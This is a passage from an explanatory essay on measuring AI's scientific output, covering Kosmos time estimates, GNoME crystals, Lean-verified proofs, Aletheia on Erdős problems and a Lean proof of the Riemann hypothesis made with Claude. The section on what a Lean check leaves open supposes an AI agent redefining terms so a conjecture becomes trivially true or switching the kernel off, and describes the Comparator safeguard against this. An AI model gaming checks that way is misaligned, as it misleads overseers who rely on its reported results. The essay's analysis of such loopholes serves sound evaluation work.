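In a stricter test, reported in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) melted together the ingredients of 34 compounds that three other databases listed as stable or nearly stable. Only three formed a predicted structure and were entirely new, while ten formed disordered versions. But they also describe an earlier study in which 15 of 16 predicted compounds, all chosen from a single, well-understood chemical family, formed as expected and were new. A predicted crystal is therefore a very uneven unit, and it remains uneven when the count is converted into the years people would have needed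 to predict the same number.

Aykol (2024), of DeepMind, reports that one team used GNoME's stability predictions to make new chlorides. But Cubuk, who co-wrote the original GNoME announcement, said in Latitude Media's *The case for using AI to refine existing materials* (2024) that AI may be better at improving known materials.

### Six months in one run

A more careful estimate of researcher time is available for Kosmos, an agent from Edison Scientific. A scientist gives it a dataset and a research objective. Kosmos then works in cycles for up to 12 hours, analysing the data, searching the literature, proposing hypotheses and keeping a shared record of its findings. At the end it writes three or four reports, citing a paper or a piece of analysis for every statement. An average run involves 166 data analyses and 1,500 papers.

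Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, estimated the equivalent human time in two ways. First, they assumed that an expert needs 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours to do a data analysis. For an average run, that gives 375 hours of reading and 332 hours of analysis, or about four months of full-time work. Second, they asked collaborating academic groups how long the groups would have needed to reach the same findings. The seven answers averaged 6.14 months, with a standard deviation of about two and a half months.

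The first method's estimate depends on how much work Kosmos did, regardless of what it found. If Kosmos had read 3,000 papers to reach the same findings, the estimate would have been more than six months instead of four. An expert who knew the field might have needed 100 papers and 40 analyses, which would take about two and a half weeks at the same rates.

The second method avoids this problem because it starts from the findings. But it relies on a few people guessing, after seeing the answers, how long work they never did would have taken. Once people know a result, it is hard for them to judge how many wrong turns they would have taken, or whether they would have found it at all. The equivalent time also only roughly doubled as Kosmos went from 5 cycles to 20, so it grew more slowly than the machine's effort.

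Neither estimate is reduced to account for errors. Mitchener and colleagues had scientists check 102 statements from three reports without seeing the code or papers behind them. The scientists confirmed 79.4 percent overall. They confirmed 85.5 percent of the statements from data analysis and 82.1 percent of those from the literature, but only 57.9 percent of those that combined or interpreted evidence, which matter most for a discovery. If a conclusion depends on three statements, each with a 79.4 percent chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is about 50 percent, assuming the errors are independent.

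Three of the seven discoveries that Mitchener and colleagues present reproduced findings people had already made. These were useful tests because Kosmos had not had access to the original findings, but the months of work they would have taken a person do not measure new knowledge.

### The cost of doing it another way

All these equivalents are replacement costs, meaning the time or money it would have taken to get the same output from people. They measure a hypothetical input and do not show whether anyone would have paid for it. A phone can easily do a billion multiplications in a second. A clerk doing one a minute would need more than 8,000 working years to do as many, but nobody would have hired a clerk to multiply the numbers that light up a screen.

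Replacement cost is more informative when people would have done the work anyway. If a laboratory was about to spend two months cleaning a dataset and an agent does it overnight, the laboratory saves up to two months, minus the time spent checking the result. The hours that scientists report saving with AI are closer to this kind of saving than the 800 years are.

National statisticians face a similar problem when they include research in gross domestic product. Since its 2008 revision, the international standard for national accounts has treated research and development as an investment. When one firm buys research from another, statisticians can use the price. But companies do much of their research in-house, and universities and government laboratories give most of theirs away. Statisticians value that research at its cost, plus a mark-up for companies.

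Measuring output by its cost hides changes in productivity, which is output divided by input. If a university spends $1 million on research each year and gets twice as many sound results in the second year as in the first, its recorded output stays the same. If AI then lets it get those same results for $100,000, its recorded output falls by 90 percent. Adjusting for inflation does not solve the problem if the price index follows the cost of salaries and equipment, as it often does.

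A market price is better evidence of value than cost, because it shows that a buyer thought the research was worth at least that much. A company that pays $5 million for the rights to a battery design expects to earn more than that from it, and so has a reason to find out whether the battery works. Prices can therefore reflect quality and usefulness, which costs do not measure.

The price of a finding leaves out its value to everyone who benefits without paying. In 1923, for example, the discoverers of insulin sold their patent rights to the University of Toronto for a dollar each. Most theorems have no price, since anyone who reads one can use it. Knowledge is also hard to sell because buyers can't judge a finding until they have seen it, and by then they may no longer need to pay. Some findings, such as a forecast that gives one trader an advantage over the rest, command a high price mainly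 because they let one party gain at another's expense.

Prices also depend on scarcity. If machines made reliable proofs very cheap, total spending on proofs could fall while mathematicians obtained far more of them. A gap ratio in dollars might then shrink while the number of unread proofs was growing fastest. A finding's value of information, which is what it is worth to a particular person making a decision, is a separate quantity.

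### Budgeting for checks

Words, hours and dollars work well for planning, where the aim is to measure inputs. A translator can charge by the word, and a journal can estimate how much its reviewers will have to read from the length of its submissions. Costs help show where the bottleneck is. If a machine-written paper costs $140 to produce and a reviewer who earns $50 an hour spends four hours on it, the review costs $200, more than the paper itself.

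The same arithmetic applies to Kosmos. Suppose that each run yields 102 statements, the number that Mitchener and colleagues checked, and that a scientist needs half an hour to check each one. A 12-hour run then takes 51 hours to check. One copy of Kosmos running without a break would complete 730 runs a year, and checking them would take about 22 people working full-time. A laboratory can use that figure to decide how many runs to start, even if it doesn't know what the findings will be worth.

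For GNoME, the scarce resource is laboratory time. The A-Lab tried its 57 targets in 17 days. At that rate, it would need about 310 years to try all 380,000 GNoME crystals.

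## Verified results as the unit

A verified result is a claim that has passed a check its field accepts, whether or not anyone can explain it. A machine proof that passes a Lean check counts even if no mathematician has read it, but most of GNoME's predicted crystals do not, because no chemist has made them. Counting only verified results excludes many of the errors that inflate raw output, but some fields accept much weaker checks than others, so a count means little without the method of checking.

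### Authors, outsiders and proof checkers

An author's own check is the weakest kind and the easiest to count. For *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) used a language model to read all 32,944 mathematics papers posted to arXiv between 1 March and 20 August 2026. In 1,712 of them, the authors disclosed that AI had contributed to the mathematics, not just to the wording or the code. Those papers yielded 717 records of named open problems, 510 of which the authors described as fully resolved. Jin and colleagues did not check the proofs, so the 510 are claims of success.

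A check by an outsider is stronger, because outsiders have less reason to want the result to be true and may not share the author's blind spots. In experimental fields, another team repeats the experiment, which is called replication. In mathematics, a referee works through the argument. The A-Lab team's own check classed 41 materials as new, but that claim failed when other chemists re-examined the measurements.

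Outside checks take a lot of expert time. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, used thirty referees to assess 39 machine-written solutions to ten problems. Each solution had two or three referees, which makes roughly 100 reports, and the organisers must repeat the process for each new system.

AI agents can take over some of this work. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes OSVerify, in which one agent proposes errors in a proof and another tests whether they are real. It found mistakes in all 11 preprints that Liu lists from OpenAI's October release. About half of that release was unverified when it appeared. Liu helped develop OSVerify and selected the examples, so they do not show how common errors are in the release. A mistake also doesn't always invalidate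 a proof.

A formal proof, such as one in Lean, takes very little work to check but more work to write than an ordinary proof, because the author has to spell out steps that a referee would accept as obvious. Authors reported using AI for formalisation or verification in only 427 of the 1,712 papers that Jin and colleagues identified.

### What a Lean check leaves open

Lean's core is a small program, the kernel, that accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms and from definitions and theorems it has already accepted. A careless setup can still let a bad proof through. Lean has a placeholder, "sorry", that stands in for a missing proof, and *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes audits in which such gaps passed checks that only compiled the code and scanned its text. An AI agent could also redefine a term so that a conjecture becomes trivially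 true, or switch the kernel off.

Adamczewski and Bloom guard against these tricks with a program called Comparator. It checks that the theorem and every definition it depends on match a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and reruns the whole proof through the kernel. A user then has to trust only the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment in which they run, which is much less than they would have to trust if a single referee had read a 100-page argument.

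Verifying a proof does not show that the formal statement means what people had in mind. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 in the natural numbers, and 1 divided by 0 equals 0. Someone who forgets these conventions can accidentally turn a hard conjecture into an easy one. Lean's kernel would also accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, since there are no such primes.

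*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, including 1,642 open conjectures. The collection's maintainers have fixed 291 statements that did not match the intended mathematics. They trace such errors to mistakes in translating a clear statement into Lean, omitted conditions in the original that specialists take for granted, and mistakes in the original itself.

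Problem 978 on the website that collects Paul Erdős's problems shows why a missing condition matters. The question is whether a polynomial *f* of degree *k* takes infinitely many values not divisible by the (*k* − 2)th power of any prime. If one such power divides every value of *f*, the answer is no, and Erdős almost certainly didn't mean to include that case. Several attempts to write the problem in Lean led to a new version that excludes that case and some values of *k*.

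Even an accurate translation of a conjecture can fail to capture the intended problem. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), another collection of open problems, excluded a common form of Vaught's conjecture, which concerns how many countable models a theory can have. In that form, the conjecture states that this number cannot fall strictly between two particular infinite sizes. The continuum hypothesis, which the usual axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute, states that there are no sizes between those two, so this form of the conjecture follows immediately for anyone who assumes it.

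An audit of 100 statements from *Formal Conjectures*, none of them open problems, found at least 14 that did not match their source. Seven of these were still valid problems of at least equal difficulty, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended. Only the weaker statements could give a machine undeserved credit.

Machines first find the statements that are accidentally easy to prove. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 statements are easy in this way, and a machine proves all of them but only 29 (3 percent) of the other 970. About half of its verified results are then proofs of something other than the intended problem. This share grows as the intended problems get harder.

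One safeguard is to have other people write the formal statement before anyone has a proof. The statement then can't have been tailored to the proof, though it can still be wrong. OpenAI took a similar approach in September 2026 with a proof that a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. According to *Formal Conjectures*, OpenAI used the collection's existing statement with only technical changes, and the proof settles two of the four alternatives in the official prize problem. Liu reports that critics nevertheless disputed whether the statement captured the informal problem.

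### Seven hundred Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, tried an AI system on all 700 that the site listed as open in December 2025. "Open" meant roughly that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a solution and found none.

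Aletheia is a Google DeepMind research agent that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language and checks them with its own verifier. In one week it produced 212 answers that the verifier marked as potentially correct. A team of mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, quickly narrowed these down to 27 candidates. Specialists then examined the 27, consulting outside experts when they were sure a proof was correct but unsure whether it was new. Twelve of the 212 answers were too ambiguous to grade, often because the question was open-ended.

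| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems listed as open | 700 |
| Answers that passed Aletheia's own verifier | 212 |
| Answers that people could grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 |
| Of these, apparently new | 4 |
| Apparently new and complete | 2 |

Of the 63 correct answers, 50 solved a version of the problem that Erdős did not intend, and many of these versions were trivial. The cause was usually notation. Nobody had told Aletheia the website's conventions, so it often picked another valid meaning of a technical term. In other cases the website, or Erdős himself, had misstated the problem. Feng and colleagues point out that a formal check would not have caught any of this.

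Nine of the 13 remaining answers had already been published. For five problems, Aletheia found the published solution and cited it. For each of the other four, it produced a proof that people later matched to an earlier one. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper had settled one of these four problems, apparently without its authors realising it. Another was nearly identical to a question from a 2012 selection test for China's Olympiad team. Feng and colleagues found no sign in Aletheia's logs that it had copied these proofs, but Aletheia may have learned them in training.

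Checking for earlier solutions took the team longer than checking the mathematics. The number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to four, first as the team searched the literature, then after outside experts saw the results, and again after publication. Four is an upper limit because the number could fall further.

Correctness was not always clear either. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's first proof for problem 1051, which is about whether certain infinite sums are irrational. Four accepted it. The fifth rejected it because one step of the proof used "standard comparison theorems" without giving details, and discussion did not settle the disagreement. The team used a proof from another run instead, and a mathematician later wrote it in Lean.

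### Why 13 out of 700 is not a success rate

Aletheia found complete and apparently new solutions to 2 of the 700 problems, or 0.3 percent. Counting all 13 gives 1.9 percent, but that figure does not measure how often Aletheia can solve an open problem, because nine of the 13 were not really open and Aletheia answered only part of the question for two others.

The 700 is also an unreliable denominator. Some of the other problems on the list probably have forgotten solutions too, and some are badly stated, so nobody knows how many open problems Aletheia faced. People also never graded the 488 answers that its verifier rejected. If the verifier rejected correct proofs, the true number of solutions is higher than 13. The 6.5 percent of graded answers that were correct and on target is useful for estimating how much a team must read. At that rate, it would read about 15 answers to find a good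 one.

A success rate requires a fixed list of problems, a fixed budget and a verdict on every attempt. Adamczewski and Bloom meet these conditions with 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, a limit of $300 per attempt and Comparator as the judge. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3 percent, and four other models solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets and varying setups, Astra solved five of the 68, at a total cost of more than $220,000. The rate therefore depends on spending, even with the same problems and model.

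Most reports of AI solving open problems give no such rate. Adamczewski and Bloom call them "a numerator without a denominator", because people announce successes and seldom failures. The public register of AI work on Erdős problems, a wiki started by the mathematician Terence Tao, has the same limitation, but it sorts contributions by type, so readers can tell new proofs from solutions found in the literature. Scientific American reported that AI had helped move about 100 problems to the "solved" column between October 2025 and February 2026, mostly by finding solutions in the literature. Feng and colleagues counted only eight problems that AI had by then solved on its own with a new proof, and two more that it had partly solved.

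Those counts are from early 2026, and some later solutions were far more important. Bloom, who once criticised the use of his website as a test of AI, says many of the problems that AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known methods. But he calls the solutions to three famous problems a watershed. One of those problems is about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. A plain count gives these three solutions no more weight than any others.

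### Theorems without limit

A more basic objection is that a program can produce true theorems without limit. In his 1976 memoir, *Adventures of a Mathematician*, Stanislaw Ulam estimated that about 200,000 theorems were published a year, by multiplying the number of journals by the issues per year, the papers per issue and the theorems per paper. A simple program can write "1 + 1 = 2", "1 + 2 = 3" and so on, each with a valid Lean proof. At 100 a second, it would pass Ulam's figure in about 33 minutes. Each sum would add one to a plain count of verified results, the same as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

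Excluding sums from the count would not help much, because a program can also join any two known theorems with "and", or take a theorem that holds for all numbers above 100 and restate it for all numbers above 101. These results are correct, and most are unpublished. A count of verified results therefore needs a test of significance as well as correctness.

The simplest way to exclude trivial results is to count only answers to questions that somebody had already asked. This rules out statements like "1 + 2 = 3", and a machine cannot raise its count by inventing questions if people fixed the list before it started. But a result that answers a listed question can still be minor. Feng and colleagues judge that none of their four new solutions to Erdős problems deserves a paper of its own, and that some are at the level of student exercises. They suspect that mathematicians may have found the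 same results years ago and thought them too minor to publish.

Bloom applied a stricter test when he picked the 68 conjectures from 652 open problems. He chose only problems whose solution, if a person had found it, would be worth a paper in a high-level journal. He admits that the choice was subjective and that another mathematician would have made a different list. But he made it before anyone knew which problems a machine could solve, so it could not favour the machine's successes.

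Tests based on existing questions miss results that nobody thought to ask for. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds it harder to discover the right lemma (an intermediate result on the way to a theorem) than to prove that lemma. A machine that found such lemmas would get no credit for them on a fixed list of questions. An evaluator could instead count the results that other proofs go on to use, but that takes years, and machines could inflate this count too by building on each other's trivial theorems.

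### When the test takes years

In experimental fields, a machine can propose a claim long before anyone can test it. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his team spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads resistance to antibiotics. In 2024, before they had published the answer, he put the problem to Co-Scientist, an AI agent. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, Co-Scientist returned five possible explanations within two days and ranked the team's own answer first. Penadés knew the answer was correct only because his team had already done the experiments, and for a new problem he would have had five untested hypotheses.

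Robin, an agent from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, identified a candidate treatment for a common cause of blindness. Blekhman writes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that Robin and a second agent took hours to read, refine hypotheses and interpret data, work that usually takes a team weeks or months. The time saved does not shorten a clinical trial, and the treatment remains a candidate until a trial succeeds.

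When AI makes hypotheses easier to produce but not easier to test, testing becomes the bottleneck. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a year, and AI raises the number it generates from 12 to 100. If one in ten hypotheses used to survive testing, the laboratory gained one confirmed finding a year. AI can raise that number by helping it choose better hypotheses to test. If three in ten then survive, it gains three findings a year. Its output of hypotheses has risen more than eightfold, but its output of confirmed findings has only tripled and cannot exceed ten a year unless the laboratory finds a way to test more.

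Research on AI itself lies between mathematics and biology, because its experiments run on computers and can finish within days. But many of its questions have no built-in score. Agents now make progress on AI research tasks where success is easy to verify, but AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that such tasks cover only a narrow part of the work. In two case studies, agents took on the central question of an unpublished paper and did all the engineering without help. The papers' authors graded the results and rejected both. This kind of grading works for open-ended questions, but each verdict requires people who have spent months on the same problem.

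### Where the count works

Verified results work best as a unit in pure mathematics, where results are easy to check, anyone can repeat the check, and the verdict does not depend on who wrote the proof. The same proof-checking kernel can check theorems from people and machines. If people fix the list of problems and vet the formal statements beforehand, the number of verified results measures how many known questions a producer can settle, which counts of papers or computing hours do not.

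Even within mathematics, comparisons between fields are risky. Lean users rely on a shared library of definitions and theorems called Mathlib, which covers some areas much better than others. Adamczewski and Bloom note that a model may find a correct argument and still fail to formalise it because Mathlib lacks standard results the argument needs. Number theory and combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, make up more than half of *Formal Conjectures*. A count of Lean proofs would therefore make machines look stronger in those fields than in geometry, for example, partly because of what volunteers have chosen to add to Mathlib.

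In biology or materials science, a count of verified results is useful because a confirmed finding is worth more than a hypothesis. But the count measures laboratory capacity at least as much as machine ability.

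## Understood results as the unit

An understood result is a verified result that some human community can explain, criticise and build on. A machine proof can pass a Lean check on the day it appears, but people may need years to understand it, and some proofs will never be studied. Whether knowledge has grown in the meantime depends on what scientific progress is. Philosophers have defended at least four answers, and each implies a different unit.

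### Four views of progress

Alexander Bird holds that science progresses by accumulating knowledge, and that true beliefs alone are not enough. A community that based its beliefs on astrology and happened to be right would not have knowledge, because it was right by luck. The unit that fits this view is the verified result, because a check separates knowledge from a lucky guess. Heidari and Mohseni point out that people can also acquire knowledge by testimony. A mathematician who trusts a proof checker can therefore know that a theorem is true without following its proof.

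Larry Laudan doubted that anyone could tell whether science was getting closer to the truth, so he left truth out of his measure of progress. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), he measured progress by the problems a theory solves, weighted by importance, minus the anomalies and conceptual difficulties it creates. On this view, correct theorems that answer nobody's question add nothing to progress, however many there are.

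Ilkka Niiniluoto measures progress by truthlikeness, or closeness to the truth. Newton's mechanics, for example, is strictly false but closer to the truth than Aristotle's. The unit is then how much closer science's answer to a question gets to the true answer.

That distance can depend on vocabulary, as David Miller showed with an example about the weather. Suppose it is hot, rainy and windy. A forecast of "cold, rainy and windy" contains one mistake, and "cold, dry and still" contains three. We can also call the weather Minnesotan if it is hot and rainy or cold and dry, and Arizonan if it is hot and windy or cold and still. The actual weather is then hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. In these terms, the first forecast is wrong on all three points, while the second is wrong only about the heat. Both vocabularies can express the same facts, but the forecasts rank in opposite orders. Niiniluoto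 accepts that the measure depends on which concepts inquirers care about, so somebody has to choose them, much as they would have to choose weights for a plain count.

Finn Dellsén argues that science progresses when understanding increases, meaning that scientists grasp how to correctly explain or predict more aspects of the world. In one of his examples, Albert Einstein explained in 1905 that tiny grains jitter in water, which is called Brownian motion, because molecules collide with them. Scientists still disagreed about whether molecules existed, so the explanation arguably brought understanding before it brought knowledge. Dellsén's view implies that we should count understood results.

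### Verified and understood findings

Heidari and Mohseni build their accounting on Dellsén's view. A new verified finding is only potential progress for them until the community understands it.

Heidari and Mohseni divide understanding into three dimensions. Comprehension is the ability to explain a claim along with its assumptions, methods and limits. Critical assessment is the ability to challenge the claim and reject it if necessary. Capability retention means that the community keeps the skills it needs without becoming wholly dependent on a particular AI system. For a proof, this would include reproducing the argument without the machine and extending its methods to new problems. Heidari and Mohseni expect heavy use of AI to erode critical assessment and capability retention most. But they note that even someone who checks a machine proof line by line may learn that the theorem holds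 without learning why, which falls short of comprehension.

Understood results cannot be the unit on both sides of the gap ratio. A machine's result would count only after people had understood it, so the ratio could never rise above 1, no matter how many proofs went unread. The ratio works if the unit is the verified result, because machines can produce more verified results than people understand.

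Heidari and Mohseni look at the gap between verified and understood findings, which they call one indicator of a field's dependence on AI. They leave each field to decide how large a gap to accept.

The gap is a crude measure of dependence because it counts unexplained results equally, whether or not anyone uses them. A single unexplained result on which 200 later papers rest matters more than 400 that no one cites. Two of Heidari and Mohseni's other proposals would supply better data. Papers reporting an AI-found result would state whether any human can explain why it holds, and researchers would have to disclose any unexplained finding their arguments rely on. An analyst could then calculate what share of a field's new arguments rest on something nobody understands. Heidari and Mohseni also propose first explaining the findings that many others depend on, or whose failure would be harmful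 or hard to reverse.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is the conjecture that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on a single line, the complex numbers with real part 1/2. These zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. If the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to any given size stays close to a known estimate.

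On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for a family of related functions. The release consisted of 175,187 Lean files, about 17 million lines, with no readable account of the argument. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checkers had accepted it. The communities left explaining the new ideas to later work.

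Alpöge himself had not yet mastered much of the mathematics involved. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

Some press reports misleadingly gave the proof's length as 250,000 pages. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, explains that Alpöge had written versions of more than 250,000 pages but released only the Lean code. The argument turned out to need far less space. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a rewritten Lean proof of the same theorems, in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the compact edition passed all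 his checks.

Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, a report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, estimates that the compact edition would run to fewer than 1,300 pages if the original ratio of lines to pages still held. At the same ratio, the readable edition would take about 5,100 pages. Both figures are guesses, because neither is the length of an actual paper and the ratio comes from a very wordy document. Still, they show that page count is a poor measure of how much there is to understand.

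Much of the original code was not new mathematics either. According to Jay, the final argument needs only 6.6 percent of it. The rest builds the tools for that argument, many of them established theories that Mathlib did not yet contain. People already understood those theories, although not in this form. Only one of the 175,187 files contained comments.

### How far the explanation has got

People have since explained the outline of the proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an online guide to the Lean code, reduces it to one hard estimate and two well-understood steps. The estimate puts an upper limit on certain weighted sums over primes. A zero to the right of the critical line would push those sums over the limit, so no such zero exists. The symmetry of the zeta function then rules out zeros to the left.

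The estimate is the hard part. It uses chains of theta lifts, each of which turns one highly symmetric function into another. For sums over primes up to *x*, a chain has about √*x* lifts, or about a thousand when *x* is a million.

Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide the day after the release and a 265-page version the day after that, both written with the help of AI models. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from the main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), posted on 2 December, gives a short derivation but states that it does not derive the remaining arithmetic bound. Hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear the mathematician Jack Thorne speak about the proof (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*).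 The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, cited by Torres, expects that distilling the proof's ideas will take years.

The four views of progress give very different accounts of what mathematics had gained by then.

| View of progress | Unit | Gain from the Riemann proof by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bird: knowledge | Verified result | The hypothesis itself, plus the theorems people had already proved on the assumption that it was true |
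| Laudan: problems solved | Solved problem, weighted by importance | One of the most important problems in mathematics, plus others that it helps to solve |
| Niiniluoto: closeness to truth | Movement towards the true answer | Little, because most mathematicians already expected the hypothesis to be true |
| Dellsén: understanding | Understood result | An outline of the argument, without a full explanation of the main estimate |

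Even on Bird's view, it is unclear how many results to count. The release proves five main theorems, which depend on 1,484,729 definitions and supporting results, according to Rubinstein's check. On Niiniluoto's view, the gain could be zero. If a theory includes everything that follows from its axioms, proving a new theorem cannot bring the theory closer to the truth, just as the theorem carries no bits in Shannon's theory.

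The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that people should be able to understand a proof and share its ideas. A traditional proof lets readers check the theorem, at least in principle, without trusting anyone's word. This is a good argument for Dellsén's unit, since 17 million lines of code gave people little they could grasp. It is weaker against Bird's, because people can know something on the word of a reliable source. Calling the triumph empty also ignores how knowing that the hypothesis is true affects other mathematicians.

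### Tao's case for rewarding digestion

In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), an essay based on his lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao argues that mathematicians should give less credit for generating proofs and more for digesting them. He uses "digestion" to mean exposition, refereeing, publication and the slow work of fitting a result into the rest of mathematics.

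Tao starts from a simple goal, to solve as many open problems as possible, and revises it each time it proves inadequate. Pursuing this goal alone produces many wrong proofs, so mathematicians must also verify them. A proof can be verified without anyone understanding it, so someone must also explain it clearly. A clear proof still contributes little unless other mathematicians accept it and use it in their own work. The last and slowest stage is canonicalisation, in which mathematicians find the result's most natural form and best proof, and it enters the textbooks. Tao considers this the most valuable stage, partly because many applications become feasible only after it. He adds that AI's success in mathematics depends on training data this process created.

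Mathematicians could once use the number of solved problems as a rough measure of the whole process, because solving a hard problem usually produced a new technique, a group of people who knew it, and eventually students and textbooks. AI speeds up the first two stages much more than the last two, so the number of solved problems no longer shows how the later stages are progressing. Journals, prizes and hiring committees still work as if proofs were scarce. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, observed in September that people had begun to use Lean as a time-stamp, claiming a theorem before writing it up in a form they could explain.

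Exposition is also hard to judge. Tao finds that AI-written proofs often give too much detail on trivial steps and too little on novel ones. Polishing can make this worse by removing signs that the author struggled with a step. Human authors tend to leave such signs, like an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers can use them to see where to slow down. As a young mathematician, Tao covered a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, but he came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers.

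Tao's rule of thumb is that authors should publish a result only if they can show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He would treat a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. By that rule, Alpöge should have waited. But Rubinstein and others could start explaining the proof within a day because the code was public. The rule therefore seems better suited to deciding who gets credit than what people may release.

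Rewarding digestion would not remove the problem of inflated counts, because machines can write expositions too. In the second batch of First Proof, a project that tests AI on unpublished research problems, referees judged both correctness and exposition. Tao reports that for seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a solution that needed at most minor revisions. He responds that authors and their tools cannot produce acceptance by the community, however good the exposition.

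### How to count understanding

Expositions are the easiest sign of understanding to count. The Riemann proof already has several, but those by Rubinstein and Holtz both leave central steps unproved, and Rubinstein's guide still does so after gaining 101 pages. Tracking which steps remain unexplained would be more informative. If Rubinstein's thirteen hypotheses were reduced to five, people would clearly have explained something, although the hypotheses are unlikely to be equally hard.

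Textbooks and courses are stronger evidence, because a teacher has to answer questions, but they take a long time to appear and may not contain the original proof. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini published a 500-page argument, with a gap, that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree. Mathematicians mostly ignored it. Niels Henrik Abel proved the result in six pages in 1824, but *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that his proof has been essentially forgotten as well. Students now learn the result through the ideas of Évariste Galois. Anyone counting understood results should therefore ask whether people can explain the theorem using any proof, since few could reconstruct Ruffini's or Abel's.

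Later research is another sign of understanding if it uses the ideas of a proof, not just its conclusion. *On the Fujii conjectures* (Neroli, 2026) uses the Riemann hypothesis for one of the related functions to disprove one conjecture from 1988 and prove another. Both concern the tendency of primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 to outnumber those that leave a remainder of 1. Neroli's argument would work just as well if the hypothesis were an axiom, so it is no evidence that anyone understands the proof of the hypothesis. A paper that adapted the chains of theta lifts to a different problem would be much better evidence. Citation counts don't distinguish these two uses.

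Oral defence tests understanding most directly. Universities already use it in qualifying examinations and job talks, as Heidari and Mohseni point out. The two care less about whether researchers used AI than about whether those researchers can defend the work without it. An examiner can ask what would fail if one assumption were dropped, which is hard to answer from a memorised summary.

Examining people on every result would take too long, but a field could examine them on a random sample. Suppose machines issue 1,000 verified results in a year, and a panel draws 50 and looks for people who can defend each one. If it finds such people for ten of them, about 200 of the 1,000 are probably understood, and the gap ratio is 5. With a sample this small, the number understood could reasonably be anywhere from 90 to 310, which gives a ratio between about 3 and 11. If each defence takes three experts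 half a day, the whole exercise would take 75 days of expert time.

A panel could also rank results by how well people understand them. Torres describes Tao doing this with three AI-assisted results announced on 20 November. Tao placed a readable proof about the Euler equations of fluid flow first, a readable but incomplete one about the Navier–Stokes equations second, and the Riemann proof last. Such a ranking is quick to make, but it cannot give a ratio because it does not show how much better people understand the first result than the last.

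### One person's grasp and a community's

The number of results a community understands can be smaller than the sum of its members' individual counts, because members may understand the same results. Suppose ten mathematicians each come to understand 20 machine results in a year. Together they have understood 20 results if they all choose the same ones, and 200 if no two of them choose the same one. In the second case, each result depends on a single person, who may retire or be wrong. If the field requires three people per result, so that they can check one another and teach newcomers, the ten can cover at most 66.

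A community can also understand something that none of its members understands completely. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, fills well over 10,000 journal pages by many authors, and mathematicians rely on one another for different parts of it. The guide to the Riemann proof divides the argument into 14 components, which different specialists could master.

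A group can divide this understanding among its members only up to a point. Heidari and Mohseni cite the philosopher Kenneth Boyd's warning that group understanding becomes empty if no member has to grasp anything. They require people to hold each part of the understanding, and the community as a whole to be able to check and contest the claim. Fourteen specialists who each knew one component would not be enough if nobody could explain how the components fit together.

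### Relying on results nobody can explain

The main objection to counting only understood results is that people have always depended on knowledge they could not explain. Few physicists can derive everything their instruments rely on, and few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does. Heidari and Mohseni reply that when one person stopped performing such a task, the understanding usually passed to someone else, such as a toolmaker, whom others could question and hold to account. But AI can take over a task without anyone holding that understanding. It can also take over the checking that would otherwise have let people find its errors.

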